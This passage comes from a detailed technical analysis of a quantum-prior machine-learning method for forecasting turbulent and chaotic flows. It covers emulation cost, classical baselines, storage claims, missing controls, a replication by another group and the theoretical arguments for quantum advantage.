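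Emulation software adds some overhead for every gate, which at this size could easily make the process ten times as slow. But an emulator, unlike a quantum processor, has access to the amplitudes at every stage, so it can work backwards through the circuit and obtain all 240 slopes in about the time of a few runs. Either way, the training would take minutes.

The emulator also gives a cleaner result, because it calculates the exact probabilities by squaring the amplitudes and doesn't need 20,000 shots or readout correction. Researchers can also include the hardware's errors in the emulation. An exact description of a noisy ten-qubit state needs a table of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, which again takes up about 17 megabytes.

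Wang and colleagues ran their own emulations, including the 15-qubit circuit for the channel flow, on graphics processors at LRZ, but the circuits didn't need such powerful machines. By the same rough arithmetic, training one 15-qubit generator for 500 rounds with the backwards shortcut would take about four minutes on a single laptop core. Training all 595 generators that the team counts for the channel flow would take about 38 hours, or under 10 hours on four cores.

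### When exact emulation becomes hard

Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so the memory needed for a complete list grows quickly:

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory | Hardware that could hold the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kB | Any computer |
| 15 | 32,768 | 524 kB | Any computer |
| 20 | 1 million | 17 MB | Any laptop |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 GB | A well-equipped laptop |
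| 32 | 4.3 billion | 69 GB | One 80 GB graphics processor |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 TB | About 220 such processors |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 18 PB | Roughly the whole memory of the largest supercomputers |

Emulation with this method is easy up to about 30 qubits, requires a supercomputer at around 40 and reaches its practical limit near 50. Storing each number less precisely makes it possible to emulate one or two more qubits.

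A program can sometimes simulate a circuit without storing the complete list of amplitudes, so the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of qubits. If the CZ gates connect the qubits in a row, as the gate count for the Garnet circuit suggests, only one gate in each layer crosses any given point in the row. Each CZ gate can at most double the number of terms needed to describe how the qubits on one side depend on those on the other, so eight layers produce at most 2⁸ = 256 terms, however long the row is. A program can then store the state as a chain of small tables, one per qubit. For 50 qubits and eight layers, the tables would hold about 6.6 million numbers, or 105 megabytes, and the result would still be exact.

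A laptop could therefore still emulate the Garnet circuit if it had more qubits but no more layers. Adding layers increases the work much faster. Wang and colleagues name about 50 qubits with fewer than 20 layers as a realistic near-term target. Towards the upper end of that range, the limit on the number of terms rises to several hundred thousand, and the largest tables become enormous. Connecting the qubits in a grid instead of a row would also make exact emulation harder. Approximate methods might still work if the trained circuit contains less entanglement than the limit allows.

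### Where the method saves time

QIML still needs a full simulation, because the quantum generator and the classical predictor both learn from its output. They could learn from measurements of a real system instead, if enough good ones were available.

Once trained, the network saves time on each new forecast. If the slices were 800 time steps apart, the simulation would need about 10 seconds on an A100 to advance from one slice to the next, or nearly 3 hours for 1,000 slices. A network with 4.5 million parameters needs perhaps a few thousandths of a second per forecast, so it could complete a 1,000-step rollout in seconds. At the same spacing, the three original simulations would have taken about 15 hours, so five or six rollouts would save as much time as those simulations took, not counting the time needed for training.

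This comparison favours the network, because the simulation calculates the whole channel in three dimensions, while the network predicts one slice at a ninth of the original number of points. A slice is enough for the team's intended use, which is to supply realistic inflow to a larger simulation. But that larger simulation still has to run, and it will often take more computing than producing the inflow.

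The quantum processor does not make the forecasts faster, since the network trained without a Q-Prior produces them just as quickly. The Q-Prior can only affect how good the forecasts are, and the quantum step adds as much as 11 hours to the preparation.

The time this method saves depends on how often a trained model can be reused. The team trained and tested its channel model at a single Reynolds number, and a faster flow or a differently shaped channel would probably require another full simulation to produce new data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a Q-Prior learned from one system might guide a model of another with similar statistics, but they leave this for future work. Even if this worked, the predictor would still need examples of how the new system changes from one moment to the next.

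## How classical models compared

QIML's forecasts of channel flow stayed closer to the simulation than those of two much larger neural networks or of a version guided by a classical generative model. None of these comparison models used the simplest classical substitute for the Q-Prior, a histogram of the velocities in the training data. For a circuit the size of the one run on Garnet, the histogram would need about as much storage as the circuit's angles.

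Wang and colleagues trained every model in the comparison on the same raw data and tested each in the same kind of rollout. The supplement to their preprint gives the parameter counts:

| Model | Parameters | What happened in the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman predictor with Q-Prior (QIML) | 4,534,872, plus fewer than 300 | Kept its structure and kept changing |
| Koopman predictor alone | 4,534,872 | Became almost static |
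| Koopman predictor with a classical prior | 4,534,872, plus 124,418 | Good large-scale structure, nearly static after step 20 |
| Koopman predictor with a small classical prior | 4,534,872, plus 300 | The prior itself failed to train |
| Fourier neural operator | 35,971,333 | Moved steadily away from the simulation |
| Markov neural operator | 45,823,681 | Moved steadily away from the simulation |

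The evidence is mostly snapshots from steps 10 to 100. The team doesn't report error scores for the two neural operators on this flow.

### The two neural operators

A neural operator is a network that learns to turn one function, such as a velocity field, into another. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) does this by splitting the field into waves of different lengths, multiplying the waves by learned numbers and adding them back together. Each wave stretches across the whole field, so one layer can carry information between distant points.

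Wang and colleagues used four such layers. Each keeps only the lowest 32 × 32 frequency components of a 64 × 64 field and handles finer detail through a second path that treats every point separately. The network carries 128 versions of the field at once, so each frequency component it keeps needs a 128 × 128 table of multipliers. These tables are why the parameter count is so high, even though the team stored them in factorised form.

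The Markov neural operator (MNO) has a similar structure, but its designers intended it for chaotic systems. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one. It also has a safeguard against runaway forecasts:

next state = ρ × (network's prediction) + (1 − ρ) × 0.8 × (present state)

The factor ρ is close to 1 when the current state is a normal size and close to 0 when it is far too large. An oversized state therefore shrinks by about 20 per cent per step until the network can take over again. A forecast that has frozen near the average flow is a normal size, so the safeguard does not restart it.

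Wang and colleagues report that most of the classical forecasts either relaxed towards a smooth average or developed unphysical patterns, but they do not say which network did which. They attribute the operators' failure to errors building up during a rollout and to the lack of a governing equation for the channel slices. They acknowledge that both operators perform well where the governing equations are known, as in Kolmogorov flow.

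QIML's own predictor faces both difficulties, but it was trained with a penalty for producing the wrong mix of velocities, and the operators were not. The test therefore changed both the network and the statistical guidance. Training the FNO with the Q-Prior in its loss would separate their effects, and the penalty does not require a Koopman network. The team leaves open whether other classical models could use the Q-Prior as well as theirs does.

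The size difference between QIML and the classical models is also smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. It says that QIML needs "orders-of-magnitude fewer trainable parameters" than its rivals, but that is true only of the Q-Prior, which can't forecast anything by itself. With its predictor included, QIML has about an eighth as many parameters as the FNO and a tenth as many as the MNO. A larger network also isn't necessarily a stronger rival. The training set contains about 476 snapshots of 4,096 velocities, or about 2 million numbers, so the FNO had roughly 18 parameters for every number it learned from. The supplement gives one configuration for each operator and doesn't describe a search for better ones.

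The "leading partial differential equation solvers" in the paper's abstract are these networks, not full simulations. The supplement uses the term "neural PDE solver", which researchers sometimes apply to a network that learns to imitate an equation's solutions. The main text calls the FNO and MNO "two leading ML models".

In the June 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues reuse the FNO and MNO channel forecasts from the April paper, so these results aren't an independent repeat. The new comparison is on weather data. QIML beat the FNO and a later variant of it at every lead time beyond 24 hours, while the operators remained competitive at shorter ones. The team left out large weather models such as GraphCast because they use finer grids and more variables.

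### An autoencoder in place of the circuit

The most direct test of the quantum circuit kept the Koopman predictor and replaced the Q-Prior with a classical one, which the team calls a C-Prior. It came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained to generate new samples resembling the training data. The first network, the encoder, turns each sample into a short code with some randomness. The second, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the sample from the code. Training also pushes the distribution of codes towards a standard bell curve, so the decoder can then turn random numbers drawn from that curve into new samples.

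VAEs are best known for modeling complicated data such as images. Wang and colleagues gave theirs one velocity at a time, so it only had to learn how often each velocity occurs. It used 124,418 parameters to do this, more than 400 times as many as the quantum circuit.

The resulting forecast reproduced the large-scale structure about as well as QIML did, but after step 20 it gradually settled into a nearly fixed pattern. It also contained slightly too little energy at the smallest scales. The team then tried a VAE with about 300 parameters, which didn't train stably and collapsed to a smooth average.

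This is evidence that the circuit was more compact than a VAE. It is much weaker evidence about classical models in general, because a VAE uses far more parameters than are needed to describe one curve. A sum of ten bell curves, for example, needs only 29 numbers: ten centres, ten widths and nine independent weights. VAEs of any size can also collapse, which happens when the decoder ignores the code and returns nearly the same value every time. The 300-parameter model may therefore have failed more because of its type than because of its number of parameters.

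The large VAE's frozen forecast is harder to explain. The predictor receives the prior only as a distribution of velocities, without information about whether a circuit or a network produced it. Two nearly identical distributions should therefore guide the predictor in nearly the same way, and the supplement describes the differences between these two distributions as small. Garnet's Q-Prior led to a forecast that had a visibly misplaced velocity peak but didn't freeze.

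One possibility is that the two priors had errors in opposite directions. Hardware noise tends to widen a distribution, while a VAE tends to narrow it, because a decoder that can't distinguish a speed of 4 from a speed of 6 often outputs 5. A target that is too narrow penalises the fastest and slowest fluid, which would encourage a forecast to freeze. The result could also be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated training of the predictor with either prior.

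The supplement describes different training objectives for the two priors. The VAE minimised a reconstruction error plus a penalty on its codes, while the circuit minimised the MMD, which directly compares the circuit's distribution with the target. Yet the supplement also says that the priors had the same data, objective and training protocol, and differed only in how they represented the distribution. A classical model trained on the MMD would have been a closer match to the circuit.

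### The storage claim

Wang and colleagues describe QIML's advantage as partly one of memory, because the files that store the trained circuits are far smaller than the flow data:

| System | Raw data | Q-Prior files | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 300 MB | 0.25 MB | About 1,200 to 1 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 400 MB | 0.40 MB | About 1,000 to 1 |
| Channel flow, emulator | 500 MB | 2.3 MB | About 200 to 1 |

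For the Garnet circuit, the supplement gives 2.0 MB and a ratio of about 250 to 1. The first row doesn't match the supplement's own calculation, in which 1,200 files of 1 kB each total 1.2 MB, for a ratio of 250 to 1.

The channel-flow ratio depends heavily on what counts as raw data. The 500 MB covers three velocity components on a 192 × 192 grid in double precision. The predictor works with one value per point on a 64 × 64 grid in single precision. In that form, all 595 snapshots take up 9.7 MB, only about four times the size of the files.

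A larger problem is that the comparison is between raw data containing every snapshot and a summary, the Q-Prior, from which no one could recover a snapshot. Any summary is much smaller than its source. The average velocity, for example, takes up 8 bytes, so the same method would give a compression ratio of more than 60 million to 1. QIML also still needs the raw data, because the predictor trains on the snapshots.

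A fairer comparison is between the circuit and another way of storing the same summary. The team reduced the histogram to 256 bins when it moved to Garnet, and the simplest way to store that is as a list of 256 probabilities. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the list sizes below are calculated from the paper's figures, at 8 bytes per number.

| What is stored | Numbers | Size |
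|---|---|---|
| One Garnet circuit | 240 angles | 1.9 kB |
| One histogram | 256 probabilities | 2.0 kB |
| 595 Garnet circuits, as reported | Not stated | 2.0 MB |
| 595 histograms | 152,320 probabilities | 1.2 MB |

A single prior takes up practically the same space whether it is stored as a histogram or as circuit angles. For 595 priors, the histograms would take up less space than the reported files, because those files contain more than the angles. If the forecasting model needed only one combined Q-Prior, as the public code suggests, either method would reduce 500 MB to about 2 kB. This ratio of roughly 250,000 to 1 is far better than the one the paper claims, but it would not be an advantage of the circuit, since a histogram would achieve it too.

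The histogram is also ready to use, whereas getting a distribution from the angles requires running the circuit again on a quantum processor or an emulator. This affects the team's proposal that computing centres could exchange compact Q-Priors instead of large datasets. Angles trained on one noisy processor may partly compensate for that machine's faults, so they could give a different distribution on another.

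### Why more qubits could change the result

The histogram is competitive because it is small. Each added qubit doubles the number of probabilities in a complete table but adds only a few angles to each layer of the circuit. With eight layers and three angles per qubit in each, the sizes would grow as follows:

| Qubits | Complete table | Circuit angles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 kB | 1.9 kB |
| 15 | 262 kB | 2.9 kB |
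| 20 | 8.4 MB | 3.8 kB |
| 30 | 8.6 GB | 5.8 kB |
| 50 | 9 million GB | 9.6 kB |

A few dozen numbers can describe the distribution of one velocity because it is a smooth curve, so splitting it into a million bins would be pointless. The prior needs a large table when it describes several places together. With 32 velocity bins per place, two places need 1,024 probabilities, four need about a million and ten need about 10¹⁵. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues extend the Q-Prior in this direction.

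The last column is valid only if eight layers can still represent the distribution, which was not tested in the April paper. A complete table is also the least efficient classical method at that size, because classical programs can leave out empty bins or use a formula based on regularities in the data.

The team argues that entanglement lets a few angles describe correlations that a classical model would need many parameters to capture. Wang and colleagues estimate that even a slimmed-down neural network would need about 250,000 weights to represent an arbitrary distribution over 1,024 points, compared with the circuit's 300 angles. But a plain list of those 1,024 probabilities has only 1,023 independent entries, so the network is a poor standard of comparison. The comparison is also uneven because it requires the network to be able to represent any distribution, which a circuit with 300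 angles can't do.

The follow-up has a better test. It describes the joint statistics of two places in the weather data with 170 circuit parameters, against 1,023 for the complete table, and adds three classical models of limited size:

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Quantum circuit | 170 |
| Mixture of bell curves without tilt | 169 |
| Low-rank factorisation of the table | 128 |
| Model that predicts one bit at a time | 61 |

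Wang and colleagues report an error of 0.023 per cent in the circuit's covariance, a measure of how strongly the two places vary together. The best classical model's error was 0.37 per cent, about 16 times as large. The classical models were competitive on other measures of the distribution.

This is an advantage over those three models on that measure, but covariance is a single number, and the forecasting model in the main weather test used only that number from the Q-Prior. Storing it directly takes 8 bytes. A single bell curve that can tilt has five parameters and can match almost any covariance. The circuit's precision also didn't carry over to hardware. When the team ran a 170-parameter generator on Garnet, the normalised covariance was 0.66 ± 0.088, compared with 0.963 in the data.

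### Controls that the paper doesn't report

Neither the published article nor the preprint's supplement reports a forecast guided by the data's own histogram. This would be the most informative control, and it should be easy to run because the team probably already has the histogram as the circuit's training target. They could skip the quantum step and train the predictor once more with the histogram, ideally from several random starting points.

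If that forecast matched QIML's, the benefit would come from the statistics rather than the circuit. If it froze while QIML's did not, the circuit would be adding something useful, perhaps by smoothing the target, though smoothing seems unlikely to matter much for a 256-bin histogram built from millions of velocities.

The June weather experiments suggest that the first outcome is more likely. Wang and colleagues ran a control with a classical covariance target of matching scale and concluded that the gain came from holding the forecast to long-run statistics. In another test, they penalised forecasts in which planetary waves in two bands of latitude were out of step, using a target taken directly from the training data. Used without the Q-Prior, this penalty raised the forecast's correlation with the real weather pattern at 144 hours from 0.2595 to 0.2740.

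The study also lacks a control using a small tensor network, a classical method that stores a distribution as a chain of small tables. An emulator can store a circuit with few layers in the same way. For ten qubits, a chain with at most four terms at each link contains 232 numbers, almost exactly the size of the Garnet circuit. That chain can represent limited entanglement, and one with 32 terms per link can reproduce any ten-qubit state exactly. Wang and colleagues argue that classical imitations of quantum methods can't use entanglement natively to represent complex correlations efficiently. This limitation could matter in large circuits, but ten qubits are too few for it to rule out a tensor network.

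The paper also doesn't test QIML against classical methods that already train forecasts to preserve an invariant measure. *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues trained neural operators with a penalty for errors in long-run statistics. The FNO and MNO in the UCL comparison had no such penalty. In 2024, Schiff and colleagues introduced DySLIM (Dynamics Stable Learning by Invariant Measure), which adds the difference between the distributions of predicted and observed states to the training loss.

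Wang and colleagues say that DySLIM inspired QIML's combination of penalties, and that DySLIM's developers had already used the same Kuramoto-Sivashinsky dataset. A direct comparison on that system would therefore have been practical. The main difference between the methods is that DySLIM compares predictions with samples of the data, while QIML first trains a circuit on such samples and then compares predictions with the circuit's output.

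The UCL team is concerned that estimates from samples are slow and inaccurate, which is reasonable for the distribution of entire flow fields. But the quantum circuit also learns from samples, so any error in them affects it too. The April Q-Prior avoids most of the difficulty by describing single velocities, and a classical method could do the same.

### A test by another group

Zhou and colleagues, from the Shanghai quantum computing company TuringQ and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published their study in November 2026. They reused parts of QIML but didn't repeat the channel-flow test or the runs on Garnet. They wanted a single prior that adapts to different conditions, such as different Reynolds numbers, without retraining for each.

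They first tested how well several models learned a 256-bin histogram for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for convection. Their error measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap:

| Model | Parameters | Conditions tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original QIML circuit, emulated | 192 | One | 0.0710 |
| New graph-based circuit, emulated | 2,976 | One | 0.0006 |
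| New graph-based circuit, emulated | 2,976 | 96 | 0.0005 |
| Deeper QIML-type circuit, emulated | 2,976 | 96 | 0.0006 |
| Classical neural network | 2,963 | 96 | 0.0012 |
| Photonic hardware with classical layers | 1,862 | 96 | 0.0046 |

The first row is relevant to the storage claim because the original circuit, with 192 angles for 256 bins, was only slightly smaller than the table it was learning. It reproduced that table imperfectly even without hardware noise. The Lorenz histogram covers two quantities, so it may be harder to learn than the velocities in a channel. A deeper version of the same circuit did far better, but it started from a state that already contained averages of the training data.

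That head start complicates the comparison with the classical network, which lacked it and had about twice the error of the best circuits. All the emulated circuits with 2,976 parameters had the head start. A simpler classical method would store the histograms for the five training conditions, 1,280 numbers in total, and interpolate between them.

Zhou and colleagues then used the graph-based prior to train forecasting models. For two of the three systems, they took the data and the predictor designs from QIML:

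| System | Forecast steps | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 500 | 32.9% |
| Kolmogorov flow | 318 | 66.0% |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 500 | 1.42% |

The UCL team reported reductions of 6.57 per cent for Kolmogorov flow and 17.25 per cent for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, almost the reverse of the Shanghai group's pattern. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the UCL results cover only the first 100 steps and the two groups' priors describe different statistics. The Shanghai prior for Kolmogorov flow, for instance, describes how the strength of the swirling motion is divided among scales.

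The Kolmogorov result supports the general idea behind QIML. Without a prior, the forecast settled into bands that hardly changed between steps 100 and 318, much like the frozen forecasts in the UCL work, while the forecast with the prior kept producing new patterns. But each figure in the table comes from one trained predictor with the prior and one without, so chance may have contributed to the differences.

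The Lorenz test is the closest to a comparison with a classical method like DySLIM, because its baseline already included a classical penalty for differences between the predicted and observed distributions. Adding the quantum prior still reduced the error by a third. However, the prior added an extra statistic as well as a quantum model, and Zhou and colleagues chose the prior's weight from three options using validation data. The forecast comparison did not include a version with the same statistic computed directly from the data.

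The priors that improved these forecasts all came from emulated circuits. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the graph-based circuit would need 28,462 CZ gates on an IBM processor, compared with about 72 for the circuit on Garnet, and would have about a 5 in 10⁴⁶ chance of running without a gate error. Their photonic version used measurements from real hardware, but its error on the Lorenz histograms was nearly four times the classical network's, even though it trained on 17 conditions instead of five.

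## The theoretical case for a quantum advantage

Maida Wang has said that QIML "appears to demonstrate" a practical quantum advantage. Wang and colleagues are more cautious in the discussion section of the April paper, where they "do not assert that QIML holds an unassailable advantage". They describe a representational and memory advantage that leads to better forecasts. They accept that a large classical generative model might learn the invariant measure and forecast just as well, but doubt it could match a quantum state's compression of the data.

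### Speed, memory and forecast quality

"Quantum advantage" most often refers to speed, where a quantum computer finishes a task that would take any classical computer impractically long. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that experiments have already achieved this for sampling, the task of producing random strings with the right probabilities. He compares the evidence to that from tests of Bell's inequality in the 1980s, which was good but left some loopholes. For quantum advantage, the remaining loopholes are scalability and verifiability.

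The results from sampling experiments don't carry over to QIML, although it also samples from a circuit. Physicists choose the circuits in those experiments because they are hard for classical computers to emulate, and a typical one has 53 qubits. QIML's circuit has ten, and a laptop can emulate it.

A quantum method has a memory advantage if it does a task with fewer qubits, or fewer stored numbers, than any classical method needs. In *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat this as separate from an advantage in speed, so a slow quantum method could still have a memory advantage. To establish one, researchers have to rule out every classical method, including untried ones.

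Better forecasts are a different kind of result, since a classical source of the same statistics might produce them too.

Huang and colleagues use the term "pseudoadvantage" for a quantum method that seems to beat all classical ones until someone finds a classical method that matches it. One of their examples is the overlap of two very long lists of numbers, x and y, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1. A quantum computer that holds both lists as amplitudes can estimate the overlap quickly. But a classical program can pick positions i at random with probability xᵢ² and average the ratio yᵢ/xᵢ:

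Σ xᵢ² × (yᵢ/xᵢ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ

On average, the estimate equals the overlap exactly, and about 10,000 picks give an error of around 0.01, however long the lists are. Since 2018, similar methods have removed the apparent exponential speed-up from several quantum machine-learning proposals.

### What Holevo's bound rules out

The argument for QIML starts from the fact that an n-qubit state has 2ⁿ amplitudes, which Wang and colleagues describe as an exponential advantage in storage capacity. The number of amplitudes alone doesn't establish such an advantage, because a classical program that outputs n random bits also has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A user can't read either the amplitudes or the probabilities directly from the output.

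Holevo's bound makes the limit precise for qubits. Suppose that a sender chooses a message x with probability pₓ and prepares n qubits in a matching state ρₓ. Whatever measurement the receiver makes, the information gained about the message, I, satisfies

I ≤ S(ρ) − Σ pₓS(ρₓ) ≤ n bits

Here ρ is the average of the possible states, and S is the entropy, which measures in bits how mixed a state is. If the sender encodes one of 1,048,576 equally likely messages in ten qubits, the receiver can identify it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, the same maximum as with ten ordinary bits.

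Measuring more copies of the state provides more information, but the number needed to recover the full distribution soon becomes impractical as qubits are added. For 10 qubits with 1,024 roughly equal probabilities, a histogram from 20,000 shots puts about 9 per cent of the total probability in the wrong bins. Matching that accuracy with 30 qubits would take about 21 billion shots, which at 0.3 milliseconds per shot is about 73 days of continuous running.

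Holevo's bound doesn't exclude every memory advantage. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a sender encodes a list of 2ⁿ numbers in the amplitudes of n qubits, and the receiver has to decide which of two sets of directions the list belongs to. This takes a number of qubits proportional to n, but a number of classical bits proportional to 2^(n/2). The receiver learns only one bit, so this doesn't violate the bound. The same encoding gives no advantage for estimating overlaps, so whether compression into qubits helps depends on the question the receiver has to answer.

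This result is hard to apply to QIML because the stored Q-Prior is a file of about 240 angles, not a quantum state. The angles are ordinary numbers that anyone can copy and send. The file is compact because the circuit is a short formula for a distribution, so the relevant question is whether an equally short classical formula exists.

### Why a summary might be enough

The team argues that a statistical summary is enough, despite Holevo's bound. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a small circuit could learn that summary from a manageable number of shots.

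A chaotic system visits only a small part of its state space. The information dimension of its attractor measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover the typical states grows as the boxes shrink. The Lorenz system, for example, has three variables, so recording each to ten bits divides its state space into 2^30 boxes, or about a billion. Its attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so the typical states occupy only around 2^20.6 boxes, or 1.6 million.

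This compression would help a classical computer too. If the attractor's dimension stays small as the description covers more locations, the list of occupied boxes stays short enough to store directly. In a large turbulent system, however, the dimension generally grows with the system's size. The list then grows exponentially, and the dimension no longer explains why a small circuit could represent the attractor.

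The other reason comes from statistical learning theory. The number of samples needed to estimate the training score grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of adjustable parameters, which is also true of suitable classical models. This limit keeps the sampling needed to score a circuit manageable, but it doesn't guarantee that some setting of the angles fits the data or that training will find one.

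### The comparison with entanglement

The claim that a quantum circuit would do better than a classical model therefore rests on the type of correlations in chaotic data. Wang and colleagues suggest that these may be "functionally analogous to quantum entanglement or contextuality". (Contextuality means that measurement results can't all be explained by values fixed in advance, regardless of which other measurements accompany them.) In the supplement, Wang and colleagues list three features that might make a chaotic measure hard for classical models:

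- Its support is a fractal, so a model has to exclude many states that the system never enters.
- At a realistic resolution, the next state depends on more than a short stretch of the recent past.
- The influence of a local disturbance spreads through the whole system, which creates correlations among distant places.

The UCL researchers argue that classical models built from local connections may need a very large number of parameters to represent a chaotic system, whereas entangling gates can connect every part of a quantum circuit.

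The comparison is a reasonable source of ideas, but a turbulent fluid is a classical system, and its correlations can be explained without entanglement. Huang and colleagues show that when observers measure two entangled particles in only one way, a pair of socks with colours chosen in advance would give the same results. Quantum correlations differ from classical ones only when the observers can choose between kinds of measurement, and the UCL team always measured the April circuit in the same way. A circuit measured in one way can still be hard for a classical computer to sample from, as in the 53-qubit experiments, but this depends on the particular circuit, and nobody has shown that it is true of a circuit trained on turbulence.

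The argument also covers only limited classical models, such as networks in which each part interacts with just a few neighbours, whereas many current generative models connect distant parts of their input directly. The April Q-Prior probably describes single velocities. If so, the entanglement in its circuit links the bits of one velocity's bin number and can't represent correlations between distant places.

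| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| An n-qubit state has 2ⁿ amplitudes | Mathematical fact |
| Measuring n qubits yields at most n bits | Proved |
| Scoring a circuit takes a polynomial number of samples | Standard theory, also true of suitable classical models |
| The measure of a turbulent flow is highly compressible | Plausible, not proved for these flows |
| Chaotic correlations resemble entanglement | Analogy |
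| A small circuit can prepare the required distribution | Assumed in general; tested only in small cases |
| Every classical model needs far more parameters | Open |

The theoretical case lacks a proven lower bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous bound for physical chaotic measures "remains an open problem". They also call part of their argument heuristic and leave a formal separation to future work.

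A ten-qubit Q-Prior cannot use far fewer parameters than a comparable classical model. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the classical model would need "orders of magnitude more parameters", but listing the probability of every measurement outcome takes only about four times as many numbers as the circuit has angles.

### Would the advantage grow with size?

The strongest objection is that a circuit that an ordinary computer can emulate in milliseconds can't demonstrate a computational advantage. Ten-qubit experiments can show that the method runs and tolerates noise, but not that it needs a quantum processor.

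The UCL team replies that the benefit should grow with the number of qubits, because a complete table of probabilities grows much faster than the circuit. This is a fair reason to test larger circuits, but they would have to remain trainable while becoming hard to simulate, and those two requirements may conflict.

The difficulty with training is the barren plateau, a region where the loss is almost flat in every direction. For many types of circuit, nearly the whole landscape becomes like this as the number of qubits increases. Suppose that the typical slope shrinks as 1/√(2ⁿ). The random error in an average falls as one over the square root of the number of shots, so detecting the slope takes about 2ⁿ shots:

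| Qubits | Shots to detect one slope | Time at 0.3 ms per shot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 3.7 days |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | About 11,000 years |

Wang and colleagues expect that, ideally, the work needed to estimate slopes will grow only polynomially. That can be true if the required accuracy is fixed, but on a barren plateau the slopes shrink exponentially, so the estimates must become exponentially more accurate.

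Researchers have designed circuits that avoid barren plateaus. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, examine whether the structure that makes these circuits trainable also makes them easy to simulate. They consider losses of the form

ℓ(θ) = Tr[U(θ)ρU†(θ)O]

where ρ is the starting state, U(θ) is the circuit and O is the quantity measured at the end. The loss is the overlap of two objects in a space whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Two such objects usually have almost no overlap, which makes the landscape flat. A circuit can avoid this by keeping the relevant part of the calculation in a much smaller space. If researchers can identify that space, a classical computer can often do the calculation there.

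Cerezo and colleagues found this pattern in all the widely used designs they examined. Some needed no quantum computer, while others needed one at the start to collect data, after which a classical computer could calculate the loss for any settings. QIML also confines its quantum work to an early stage, but its hardware training alternates between a quantum and a classical computer in every round. Collecting the quantum data at the start would remove that alternation.

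Their evidence comes from individual cases, not a general theorem. They construct an artificial exception and do not rule out that well-chosen starting angles could make other circuits trainable without making them easy to simulate. A classical simulation might also be possible in principle but too slow in practice.

The MMD loss used to train the quantum generator fits their framework fairly well, because each of its averages is an expectation value on one or two copies of the circuit's state. But calculating a loss is easier than drawing samples. A classical computer might be able to train a circuit that it couldn't sample from, and the quantum processor would then be useful for sampling after training. This would matter for QIML only if the predictor needs the samples themselves. If it needs only a few averages, a classical computer may be able to calculate those too.

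### The theorem in the follow-up preprint

In its June 2026 article, IQM mentioned a follow-up preprint with "a proven quantum-classical separation at its core" and a demonstration on weather forecasting. IQM gave no title, but the description matches the June preprint on quantum statistical memory by Wang, Xue, Coveney and Minh Chung of LRZ. The separation proven in that preprint concerns how many copies of a quantum state a user must measure to answer questions about it, not how well a network forecasts.

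The questions involve three ways of measuring a qubit, called X, Y and Z, each of which gives +1 or −1. Z is the ordinary measurement, with 0 counted as +1 and 1 as −1, while the results of X and Y depend on how the amplitudes of 0 and 1 relate to each other. A Pauli string specifies X, Y, Z or no measurement for each qubit, so n qubits have 4ⁿ strings. The value of a string is the product of its measurement results, averaged over repeated runs.

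In the theorem, a user receives identical copies of an unknown state, measures them all and keeps only classical notes. Someone then names a Pauli string, and the user must estimate the magnitude of its expectation value to within an error η, with a failure probability of at most δ.

| Measurement method | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Two copies together, one string named afterwards | About η⁻⁴ log(1/δ) pairs |
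| Two copies together, all 4ⁿ strings at once | About η⁻⁴(n + log(1/δ)) pairs |
| One copy at a time, any string named afterwards | At least proportional to 2ⁿ |

The two-copy method pairs each qubit with its counterpart in the other copy and finds which of four entangled states, the Bell states, the pair is in. Each Bell state has a definite product for all three measurements:

| Bell state | X product | Y product | Z product |
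|---|---|---|---|
| (\|00⟩ + \|11⟩)/√2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| (\|00⟩ − \|11⟩)/√2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| (\|01⟩ + \|10⟩)/√2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| (\|01⟩ − \|10⟩)/√2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A Bell measurement on two copies of a qubit in state 0 gives each of the first two Bell states half the time. The Z products average 1, and the X and Y products average 0. These are the squares of the qubit's expectation values for Z, X and Y, which are 1, 0 and 0. One set of measurements therefore gives all three squares, but squaring removes the sign, so the method recovers only the size of each value.

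According to the preprint's formula, with η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, about 3,700 pairs are enough to guarantee an answer about one string. For 16 qubits, about 31,000 pairs are enough to guarantee answers about all 4.3 billion strings. But reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies the number of pairs by 10,000.

#### Assumptions behind the separation

The one-copy limit applies to a user who doesn't know which circuit produced the state. The UCL team trained the circuit and stored its angles, so at 16 qubits it could emulate the circuit and calculate any Pauli value directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat calculation from the angles as a separate problem, which could become hard for larger circuits.

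The user also has to finish measuring before learning which string to estimate. But a stored circuit can run again at any time, and once the user knows the string, about 150 single copies are enough to estimate its value, including its sign, to the same accuracy for any number of qubits. The two-copy method is therefore most useful for examining a very large number of strings without a new set of runs for each.

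The limit is also a worst-case result. The proof uses states that are random apart from a bias towards one hidden Pauli string, and it doesn't show that states trained on weather or turbulence are equally hard. The preprint's other exponential claim, that a circuit needs far fewer parameters than a table, depends on a small circuit being able to prepare the distribution, which the theorem doesn't establish for turbulence.

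#### The April circuit

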